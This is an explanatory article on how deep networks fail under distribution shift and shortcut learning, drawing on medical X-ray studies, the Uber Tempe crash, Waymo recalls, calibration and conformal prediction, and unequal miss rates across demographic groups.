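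Many more people have a motive to avoid surveillance than to make strangers' cars crash. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a security researcher wrapped a car in a design meant to confuse Flock surveillance cameras. According to Benchmark.pl's *Nakleił na Toyotę Yaris "pelerynę niewidkę". AI nie wiedziała, co widzi* (2026), the evidence that it works is the maker's own claim. If such designs work and become popular, drivers who only want privacy could also make their cars harder for other vehicles to detect, though nobody appears to have measured this.

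## What happens when conditions differ from the training data?

A deep network can fail without anyone attacking it, because the data it receives in use never quite matches its training data. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, give the example of traffic signs photographed where it rarely snows. A network trained on those pictures may not recognise the same signs in heavy snow. Using the network in a new town, or a slow change in how people behave, can have the same effect.

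Each pair of an input x and its correct label y has some probability of turning up, which can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Fog changes P(x), the mix of images the camera sees, but a pedestrian in fog should still be labeled a pedestrian. A change in P(y) makes some classes more common and others rarer, although each class looks the same as before. A change in P(y | x) means the same image should now get a different label.

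If a disease is rarer where a network is used than in its training data, most of the network's alarms can be false even if it reads each image as well as before. Suppose a network catches 90 per cent of pneumonia cases on chest X-rays and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other images. If 34.2 per cent of the images show pneumonia, 82 per cent of its alarms are correct, but if only 1.2 per cent do, about 10 per cent of its alarms are correct. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) compared two collections with these rates of pneumonia, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) respectively. The label also differed in meaning, because the study's program counted a Mount Sinai image as pneumonia if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the NIH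 collection used.

### How much accuracy networks lose

In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a test of how well networks cope with damaged photographs. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. For each kind, they added up a network's five error rates, E₁ to E₅, and divided by the total for AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest:

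corruption error = 100 × (E₁ + … + E₅) / (A₁ + … + A₅)

A network's score is the average over the 15 kinds of corruption, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, scored about 77. Its accuracy fell from 76 per cent on clean images to about 39 per cent on corrupted ones. DINOv3, a large vision model that Meta released in August 2025, scores about 20.

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested a much subtler change by collecting 10,000 new photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Networks lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new images. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of this drop to a statistical bias in how Recht's team had matched the new images to the old ones. Correcting for the bias reduced the drop from 11.7 points to about 3.6, which they could not explain. DINOv3 scores about 88 per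 cent on the original images and 81 per cent on the new ones.

WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, collects ten datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that arose in practice. In one, a network trained to spot tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals was 93 per cent accurate on new slides from those hospitals but 70 per cent accurate on slides from a hospital it had not seen. Later methods passed 90 per cent at the unseen hospital, some of them by randomly varying the colour of the tissue stain during training. That technique depended on researchers knowing that laboratories stain tissue differently.

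Another WILDS task, identifying animals in photos from automatic wildlife cameras, has no such simple fix. On a scale of 0 to 100 that gives every species equal weight, the original network scored 47 at familiar cameras and 31 at new ones. A 2022 method built on a large pretrained model scored 60 and 46. Both scores were much higher, but the drop at new cameras was only slightly smaller, at 14 points instead of 16.

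### Networks that recognise the hospital

Networks often lose accuracy in new places because they have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what they are meant to detect. Zech and colleagues showed this with 158,323 chest X-rays. They trained a pneumonia network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and kept images from hospitals in Indiana for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

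| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

A network that used only the lungs should not score so much higher on the mixed images than on either hospital's images alone. Recognising the hospital helps only when the images are mixed, and it helps then because pneumonia was almost 30 times as common in the Mount Sinai collection as in the NIH collection. Simply ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861.

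Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. A metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right helped reveal the hospital, but so did most other regions of the image. To test whether pneumonia networks use this information, the researchers built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia, 5 per cent, but varied how the cases were split between the two hospitals. With a rate of 5 per cent at each, the AUC was 0.739 on the mixture and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the mixture but was only 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because the images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the rise on the mixture is far too large to be due to chance.

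The problem persists even when a network is built for one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked at the images.

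Testing a network at another hospital would not expose every shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It could score well at any hospital that tests it on treated patients, but would miss the untreated ones who need the diagnosis. Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Case for Local AI Development* that networks can also infer a patient's age, race and sex from an X-ray and use them as shortcuts. They compared three X-ray models by highlighting the part of an image that most influenced each one. The most accurate model, at 95.46 per cent, relied on a letter "J" in the corner, while a model with 80.22 per cent accuracy relied on the nodules themselves. They show only one image for each model, and such highlighting is inexact, but a high score clearly did not guarantee that the model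 had found the disease.

### Estimating the loss without outside data

The obvious check is to test a network at other hospitals, but developers often have no data from them. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, proposed a way to estimate the result in advance. They shuffled the pixels of every training image at random, which destroys every shape and leaves only the overall mix of light and dark. A doctor can learn nothing from such an image. If a network trained on shuffled images still beats guessing, it has probably found traces of the scanner or its settings. They subtract this advantage from the normal score:

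estimated outside AUC = normal AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

For a large set of chest X-rays from Boston, this gives an estimated AUC of 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72, and the real AUC on X-rays from Stanford was 0.73. A COVID-19 network had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.99, but the shuffled version reached 0.80, and the real AUC at another hospital was 0.64.

Across 13 datasets of X-rays, scans, heart traces, lung sounds and doctors' notes, on average the ordinary test overstated the outside AUC by 0.20 and the new estimate understated it by 0.04. But the ordinary test score was closer to the outside result for networks trained on the Stanford X-rays, and the new estimate was 0.18 too low for heart traces. The method also cannot detect a shortcut that depends on shape, so Ong Ly and colleagues warn that the estimate is not a strict lower bound. It would not account for changes over time that are unrelated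 to how a hospital takes its images, either. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* reports that a network's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger and more recent set of images.

### The crash in Tempe

A network that drives a car has to deal with an unfamiliar scene within seconds. In 2018, Uber's test car killed a woman in Tempe who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed how the car's software labelled her.

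| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
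| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car detected the woman in good time but never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The car was 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it could have stopped in about 140 feet within the braking limits its designers had set.

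When the software recognised the danger, it held back from braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. By then the car could not avoid her within its braking limits. In that case the software was designed only to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, and the car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

The NTSB named the distracted safety driver as the probable cause. She had looked down toward her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three, though the simulations assumed perfect sensors. The sequence started when the network kept changing its label for an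 unusual figure, but it was fatal because of how the rest of the system handled those changes.

### A driverless fleet and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs a far more mature system with no human driver. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus. Waymo then recalled 3,067 cars. In its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that cars stopped or stopping for a school bus would set off again before the bus had turned off its red lights or withdrawn its stop arm.

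Waymo said it had finished updating the cars in November 2025. But on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents had happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

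Recognition was only part of the problem, as an Austin case from 12 January 2026 shows. A Waymo car stopped and asked for help, as engineers want an uncertain system to do, but it got the wrong answer. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It asked a human assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

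Waymo recalled its cars twice more in 2026 over unusual scenes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), in April an empty car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. On 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in such cases failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or did both. Because the cars run the same software, a scene that one car mishandles can cause the same error in every other car that encounters it.

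### How a network can signal doubt

A car can slow down or request help only if its software can detect that it may be wrong. The simplest signal is the network's confidence, but this is useful only if the network is calibrated, so that, for example, 80 per cent of the images it labels "pedestrian" with 80 per cent confidence do show pedestrians. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern networks were often badly overconfident. When one network sorted photographs into 100 classes, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 16.5 percentage points.

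To correct this, they divided all the network's output scores by a constant T, chosen on examples held back from training. If "pedestrian" scores 3 higher than the only other label, the network's confidence is 95 per cent. With T = 2, the lead shrinks to 1.5 and the confidence to 82 per cent, but the label stays the same. Scaling the scores this way reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 1.3 percentage points.

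However, engineers fit T to familiar data, so the correction may not hold elsewhere. Zech and colleagues compared the risks their networks predicted with the real ones, using a slope that equals 1 when the two rise at the same rate. The slope was 0.047 for the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at the NIH, and 10.4 for the one trained at the NIH and tested at Mount Sinai. The same predicted risk therefore corresponded to a very different real risk at the other hospital.

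Ben Braiek and Khomh recommend filtering out unfamiliar inputs before relying on a network's confidence. One kind of detector flags an image when even the most probable label gets a low probability. This fails when the network gives a wrong label a high probability, as with the noise that Salvatore and colleagues altered so that networks classified it as a cat. Another kind measures how far the image's values in a hidden layer are from those of the training images. Both kinds require someone to choose a threshold. At 30 camera images a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary images raises 1,080 false alarms an hour, so a designer might be tempted to add a delay like Uber's.

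Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. With a target error rate of 10 per cent and 999 labelled calibration cases that the network did not train on, it works as follows:

1. Give each calibration case a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A high score means the network did badly.
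2. Sort the scores and take number (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900, counting from the smallest. This 900th smallest score is the cutoff.
3. For a new image, include every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30 per cent. If the network rates an image 50 per cent pedestrian, 35 per cent post and 15 per cent bin, the set is "pedestrian or post", and the car should slow down.

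The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of falling within the first 900, in which case the set contains the correct label. This is true for any network, although a bad one will produce large and unhelpful sets. But like test accuracy, the 90 per cent is an average, so errors can still be frequent in a small group such as children.

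The guarantee no longer holds when the data shift, because new cases don't come from the same source as the calibration data. If fog pushes the probability of the correct label below the 30 per cent cutoff for a quarter of the images, the prediction sets contain the correct label only 75 per cent of the time, and users can't tell this from the output. Engineers can correct the cutoff by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions, but only if they know how the conditions have changed.

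### Letting the network adapt

Another approach is to adjust the network to new conditions while it is in use. Tent, a method from 2021, changes a small share of the weights after each batch of images so that the network's answers become more confident. It needs no labels, and it reduced a standard network's error on ImageNet-C from about 60 to 44 per cent.

A network that adapts to new conditions without labels can become more confident in its mistakes. In 2023 Ori Press and colleagues ran the leading adaptation methods on long streams of images with slowly changing corruptions. All but one ended up less accurate than a network that had never adapted. Adapting but restoring the original weights at regular intervals worked as well as or better than these methods. Adaptation also lets an attacker who controls some of the incoming images influence the weights. If the weights change during use,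 the deployed network differs from the one that engineers tested.

Waymo has relied on slower, more cautious changes. After the flood, it barred its cars from places and times with a high risk of flooding on high-speed roads, and after the construction-zone incidents, it restricted freeway driving until it had new software. These restrictions limit the harm from a type of scene the company already knows about, but only after at least one car has driven into it.

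### Have large pretrained models solved the problem?

Models trained on huge collections of web images cope with many shifts that defeated earlier networks. Because a better network usually does better everywhere, researchers measure what they call effective robustness, as Ben Braiek and Khomh explain. It is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that other models with the same ordinary score would typically reach:

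effective robustness = shifted accuracy − expected shifted accuracy

CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, and ResNet-101, an older network, both scored 76.2 per cent on ImageNet. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP scored 60.2 per cent and ResNet-101 scored 25.2. If ResNet-101 is typical of networks with that ImageNet score, CLIP's effective robustness on sketches, meaning its accuracy above what is expected from its ImageNet score, is 35 points.

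But the web is full of sketches, so they may not have been a shift for CLIP. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in 2024 by removing drawings and other renditions from the data and training CLIP models only on natural photographs. Much of CLIP's advantage on such renditions disappeared. Large models seem to owe a good part of their robustness to having seen more kinds of image, which helps only with the kinds found online.

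Terespolsky and colleagues describe the case of silicosis, a lung disease caused by mine dust that is common among former gold miners in southern Africa but nearly absent from public X-ray collections. On an X-ray, it can look like tuberculosis. The best commercial systems had an AUC above 0.98 for telling diseased lungs from normal ones, but the best AUC was only 0.81 for detecting tuberculosis among miners who might have either disease or both. Adapting an international model with local images has limited benefit because good local data are scarce and the model can keep its old biases.

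For self-driving cars, more data has mostly moved the problem to rarer cases. NHTSA noted in 2025 that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles scene about twice a week. One driver might never encounter it in a lifetime, and a test drive of 100,000 miles would probably miss it.

Nobody knows how to list such scenes in advance. Ben Braiek and Khomh want anyone who claims a network is robust to state which changes the claim covers and how much accuracy the network may lose. Researchers can do this for blur, noise and stain colours, and networks have improved greatly at handling them. They cannot do it for everything that might appear on a road, and so far no detector of unfamiliar inputs is guaranteed to flag whatever they left out.

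## Does a network's error rate depend on who the person is?

A network may miss some people more often than others, even in familiar conditions. Researchers check for this by comparing miss rates between groups. Unfamiliar conditions, such as snow or a new hospital, can also make a network less accurate for everyone.

### Equal opportunity

Studies of detectors mostly use a standard called equal opportunity, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016. A detector meets it if its miss rate is the same in every group:

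missed in group A / real cases in group A = missed in group B / real cases in group B

If the two rates differ, researchers subtract one from the other and call the result the equal opportunity difference.

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, tested a detector called YOLOX on street photographs showing 591 children and 19,524 adults. It missed about 251 of the children and 2,468 of the adults:

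251/591 − 2,468/19,524 = 42.47% − 12.64% = 29.83 percentage points

YOLOX's overall miss rate was only 13.5 per cent, because children made up just 3 per cent of the pedestrians.

Equal opportunity suits detection because a miss is usually the more dangerous error. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may kill her, while one that detects a pedestrian who isn't there usually brakes unnecessarily. A second, practical reason is that a false detection in a street scene matches no real person, so researchers cannot assign it to a group (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Overall Accuracy*).

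Every false alarm in a hospital concerns a particular patient, but equal opportunity compares only miss rates. Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, tested a pneumonia network on X-rays of 500 men and 500 women, half of whom had the disease. It detected pneumonia in 205 of the 250 men who had it and 200 of the 250 women, so the miss rates were 18 and 20 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the network also raised false alarms for 73 women and only 55 men, so it came close to equal opportunity while exposing more women to needless scans and antibiotics.

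### Children in street photographs

Li and colleagues tested eight public detectors on 8,311 images from four collections of European and American street scenes. Two people labelled each pedestrian as male or female and as a child or an adult, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers left out anyone who was less than 50 pixels tall or more than slightly hidden. A pedestrian counted as detected if the detector's box overlapped the hand-drawn one by more than half.

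On average, the detectors missed about 44 per cent of the children and 24 per cent of the adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. The gap between women and men was only 1.19 points. Every detector missed children more often than adults, by 13 to 30 points. These gaps hardly changed when the researchers removed up to four fifths of the adults from the test, so they don't depend on how few children the test images contained. This check cannot show whether the detectors were trained on too few children.

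A small gap between a detector's miss rates for children and adults does not make the detector safe for children. CSP had a gap of only 13 points because it missed many adults too, and it failed to detect half of the children. Faster R-CNN had a gap of 21 points but missed only 26 per cent of the children.

The gap between children and adults grew from 22.45 points by day to 25.48 at night, and the detectors also missed women more often than men in dark scenes. The average age gap was about 21 points in both wet and dry weather. Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias, because three detectors no longer showed a statistically significant age gap in wet weather. The gap probably lost significance because the rainy photographs seem to contain so few children, only about 20.

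### Does body size explain the gap?

Children fill fewer pixels than adults, and detectors are known to be worse at finding small objects, which may explain why they miss children more often. Li and colleagues found that the boxes around children and the boxes around missed pedestrians both tended to be small. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because they did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, such as a nearby child and a distant adult. If detectors still missed the child more often in that comparison, the cause would have to be something other than size, such as body shape or a lack of children in the training data.

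Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared miss rates by posture instead of age. They ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities and inferred each person's posture from the recorded positions of their joints. At a confidence threshold of 25 per cent, the average miss rate was 22.5 per cent. It was 6.8 percentage points higher for people whose legs were straight and close together than for people in a walking stance. It was also 6.3 percentage points higher for people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, than for people seen from behind.

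Hidden legs mattered more than any of these. When a hip, knee or ankle was out of sight, the miss rate rose by 21 points on average, compared with 12 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 5 for part of the head. Parked cars often hide people's legs.

The researchers then repeated the analysis using only pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall. All the gaps kept the same direction and nearly the same size, so body size does not explain the differences between postures. It may still explain the difference between children and adults, which the researchers could not test because their data did not include ages.

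### A skin-tone gap that mostly disappeared

The first version of Li and colleagues' paper, from August 2023, reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. News articles still repeat this figure. In the revised version, the detectors missed light-skinned pedestrians more often, by 0.44 points.

The original gap came almost entirely from two of the eight detectors:

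| Detector, first version | Missed, light skin | Missed, dark skin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 8.1% | 38.8% | 30.7 points |
| RetinaNet | 10.8% | 38.8% | 28.0 points |
| Average of the other six | 38.3% | 38.5% | 0.2 points |

In the revised results for dry weather, YOLOX missed 3.5 per cent of dark-skinned pedestrians and RetinaNet 3.8 per cent, slightly below their rates for light-skinned pedestrians. YOLOX's miss rate for children also fell, from 53.0 to 42.5 per cent. The four detectors designed for pedestrians kept the same miss rates for children, so the change probably came from how the team ran or scored the general-purpose detectors, not from new labels. YOLOX and RetinaNet had originally both missed 306 of the 789 dark-skinned pedestrians. A common processing fault might explain the identical counts, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this. The revised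 paper's list of findings still mentions "significant bias" by skin tone, which is inconsistent with the 0.44-point gap it gives immediately afterwards.

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, had already looked for a skin-tone gap in one of the same photo collections. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards a detector for finding people and penalises false detections, although later papers often cite them as having found a higher miss rate for darker skin. Their result depended on how closely a detector's box had to fit. With a required overlap of 50 per cent, eight models averaged 92.0 for lighter skin and 91.4 for darker skin, but at 75 per cent the scores were 67.1 and 55.9.

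Overlap here means the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size but shifted sideways by a fifth of its width has an overlap of 0.8/1.2, or 67 per cent, so it passes the looser test and fails the stricter one. The models seem to have found darker-skinned people about as often as lighter-skinned people but placed the boxes around them less accurately. That agrees with Li and colleagues' revised result, which uses the looser test. A badly placed box could still matter if a car uses it to judge where a person is.

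Even the gap under the stricter test is uncertain, because the test photographs included only 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score based on so few people could be off by 17 points, which is more than the gap itself. All eight models showed the gap, but they were tested on the same 100 people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers would have needed about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people to confirm a gap of 5 points.

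### Sick patients labelled healthy

Underdiagnosis means labelling a sick patient as healthy. If a hospital uses a network to decide who sees a doctor first, an underdiagnosed patient goes to the back of the queue.

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays, separately and then combined, with 707,626 images in all. They measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is the share of sick patients whose X-rays the networks labelled "no finding". In the collection from Boston, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the American public insurance for those with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, and Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate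 than white women.

The combined data and the Stanford collection also showed higher rates for women and younger patients. But in the NIH collection, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, although the figure for the over-80s is based on very few images. The NIH hospital also admits only patients whose illnesses it is studying, so they may differ from patients elsewhere.

A newer type of model still has this problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied CheXzero, which learned from X-rays paired with doctors' written reports instead of from disease labels. They compared it with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from Stanford. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with an AUC between 0.917 and 0.938 for the three conditions the researchers highlight. But its miss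 rates differed more than the radiologists' did between women and men, between age groups, and between Black and white patients. The gaps were especially large between Black women and white men.

The comparison with radiologists includes few Black patients. If the 666 X-rays have the same mix of people as the full Stanford collection, only about 36 show Black patients, and very few can show Black women with any one condition. There is much stronger evidence that the model's own error rates differ between groups. In the Boston collection, which has more than 55,000 images of Black patients, CheXzero again underdiagnosed women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 more often than others. In a Spanish collection, the miss rates of the youngest adults and the over-80s differed by more than 20 percentage points for 45 of 48 findings.

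Age also made the largest difference in *A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models*, a 2026 study of CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. Three models missed 63 to 80 per cent of cases among patients aged 18 to 40, compared with 31 to 41 per cent among those aged 75 to 90. For the younger patients, two of the models had an AUC of 0.508, hardly better than guessing. The gaps by race and sex were smaller. All three models were less accurate overall than an older model built for the task, so better models might have a smaller age gap.

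### Where the differences come from

The usual explanation is that the training data contain too few examples of some groups. Wilson and colleagues point out that this can cause harm in two ways. The network has less information about a small group, and training gives the group less weight because errors on a few people hardly change the average loss. Their training photographs showed about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people. When they gave each darker-skinned person more weight in the loss, scores rose for both groups, but the gap under the strict test narrowed only from 6.3 points to 5.1 at best. Low weight therefore seems to explain only a small part of that gap.

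A group's small share of the data does not explain every difference in error rates. Women's X-rays made up 45 per cent of Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' combined collection, yet the networks underdiagnosed women more often than men. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' photographs, people with straight elbows were three times as common as people with bent elbows, but detectors missed those with straight elbows more often.

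Some people are harder to detect in an image. A child may fill too few pixels, and someone in a dark coat at night may hardly stand out from the background. More training examples may help, but they cannot supply detail that the camera did not record.

Labels can be wrong more often for one group than for another. The labels in the big X-ray collections mostly come from programs that search radiologists' reports for the names of diseases. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that nobody had checked whether these programs work equally well for all groups, and that doctors underdiagnose some groups. Suppose 100 women have a disease and doctors record it in only 80 of them. A network trained on these records may learn to miss the cases that doctors missed, and find 72 of the 80 but none of the other 20. Researchers who trust the records will then report a miss rate of 10 per cent, when the true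 rate is 28 per cent.

CheXzero used no disease labels, but doctors wrote the reports it learned from, and those reports could contain the same omissions. Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues (2025) report in *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI* that labels extracted by a large language model brought unexpected benefits, which suggests that the labelling method matters.

A network can also use a patient's demographic traits as shortcuts. Yang and colleagues took 480 X-rays, balanced by sex, age and race, and tested whether they could predict these traits from the values in CheXzero's last hidden layer. The AUC was 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. Three experienced radiologists did much worse on age and hardly better than guessing on race.

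Such a trait can raise a group's miss rate even if the network uses it correctly. Suppose a faint shadow is four times as likely to appear on a sick patient's X-ray as on a healthy patient's. If half of all old patients are sick, an old patient with the shadow has an 80 per cent chance of being sick. If only one young patient in ten is sick, a young patient with the same shadow has a 31 per cent chance. A network that can tell their ages and flags every patient whose risk is above 50 per cent will flag the old patient and pass the young one as healthy. Using age makes the network more accurate on average, but it will miss more of the young people who are sick.

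The pattern of errors gives some evidence about the cause. If a group's images were just harder to interpret, the network would probably produce both more misses and more false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found instead that the groups with more misses generally had fewer false alarms, so the networks leaned towards classifying these patients as healthy. Biased labels would produce that pattern, and so would a network that uses a patient's age or race, as in the example. The AUC of 0.508 for young patients in the CT study is different, because it means that two of the models could barely tell sick young people from healthy ones.

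These results don't prove that the networks rely on race or age. Yang and colleagues showed that CheXzero's internal values contain this information, but say only that it "might drive" the unequal miss rates. To establish the cause, researchers would have to remove the information without damaging anything else the network uses, then check whether the gaps close. Even closing a gap might not make patients safer, because some corrections reduce one group's misses by increasing another kind of error.

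### Commercial products and missing labels

The pedestrian studies tested public research models on single photographs. A commercial car may use a different network, combine its camera with radar or laser sensors, and get many chances to detect a person as it approaches. A detector that misses 40 per cent of children in single images would therefore not necessarily miss 40 per cent of the children a car encounters. But errors in successive frames are not independent, as with the stop-sign stickers, so the extra frames may help less than they would if the errors were independent. Carmakers could resolve this uncertainty by publishing their own systems' miss rates for children and adults.

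A car controlled by a language model could detect two pedestrians equally well and still stop for only one of them. Human drivers yield differently depending on a pedestrian's race and sex, and *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) reports that language models can reproduce this bias in their driving decisions.

Researchers often cannot compute a group's miss rate because nobody recorded who belongs to it. Three of Yang and colleagues' five X-ray collections contain no information on race. The Boston collection lacks race and insurance details for about 100,000 X-rays because the hospital recorded these details only for patients admitted to intensive care. Street photographs come with no such records, so researchers have to infer each person's group from their appearance. Wilson and colleagues left out small figures because they could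 not label their skin tone consistently, so their results do not cover distant pedestrians. Li and colleagues did not label disability, and none of the three pedestrian studies measured how often detectors miss people in wheelchairs.

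## Can unequal error rates be corrected without making anyone less safe?

Suppose a hospital finds that its network misses more sick women than sick men. Engineers can usually make the two miss rates equal, but doing so by finding more of the sick women is harder, and many published methods miss more of the men instead. The engineers must also choose which error rate to equalise, because they can rarely equalise all of them.

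### Why the measures conflict

Besides equal opportunity, researchers use three measures of fairness. Equal selection means that the network flags the same share of each group. Equal false alarm rates mean that it flags the same share of healthy people in each group. Predictive parity means that the same share of flagged people in each group are ill.

The network in the table performs equally well for both groups on two of these measures, although half of group A is ill and only a fifth of group B is.

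| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 500 | 200 |
| Ill and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Healthy and flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| Positives that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

A healthy person in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that no network can avoid such a difference while keeping both the miss rate, m, and the share of positives that are correct, v, equal across groups. Let p be the share of people who are ill in a group of N.

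1. The group has pN ill people, and the network flags (1 − m)pN of them.
2. These make up a share v of everyone it flags, so it also flags (1 − m)pN × (1 − v)/v healthy people.
3. The group has (1 − p)N healthy people. Dividing the false alarms by this number gives

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same in both groups, only the first factor can differ, and it differs whenever the illness is more common in one group.

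Chouldechova was explaining a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct, which was possible because 51 per cent of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of the white defendants.

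The conflict disappears if the condition is equally common in both groups. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that it also disappears if the network never raises a false alarm, because v is then 1 and both false-alarm rates are zero. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for networks that output a probability in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They required each probability to be accurate within each group, and the average probability to be the same in both groups among ill people and among healthy people. A network can meet all three requirements only if illness is equally common in both groups or its predictions are perfect.

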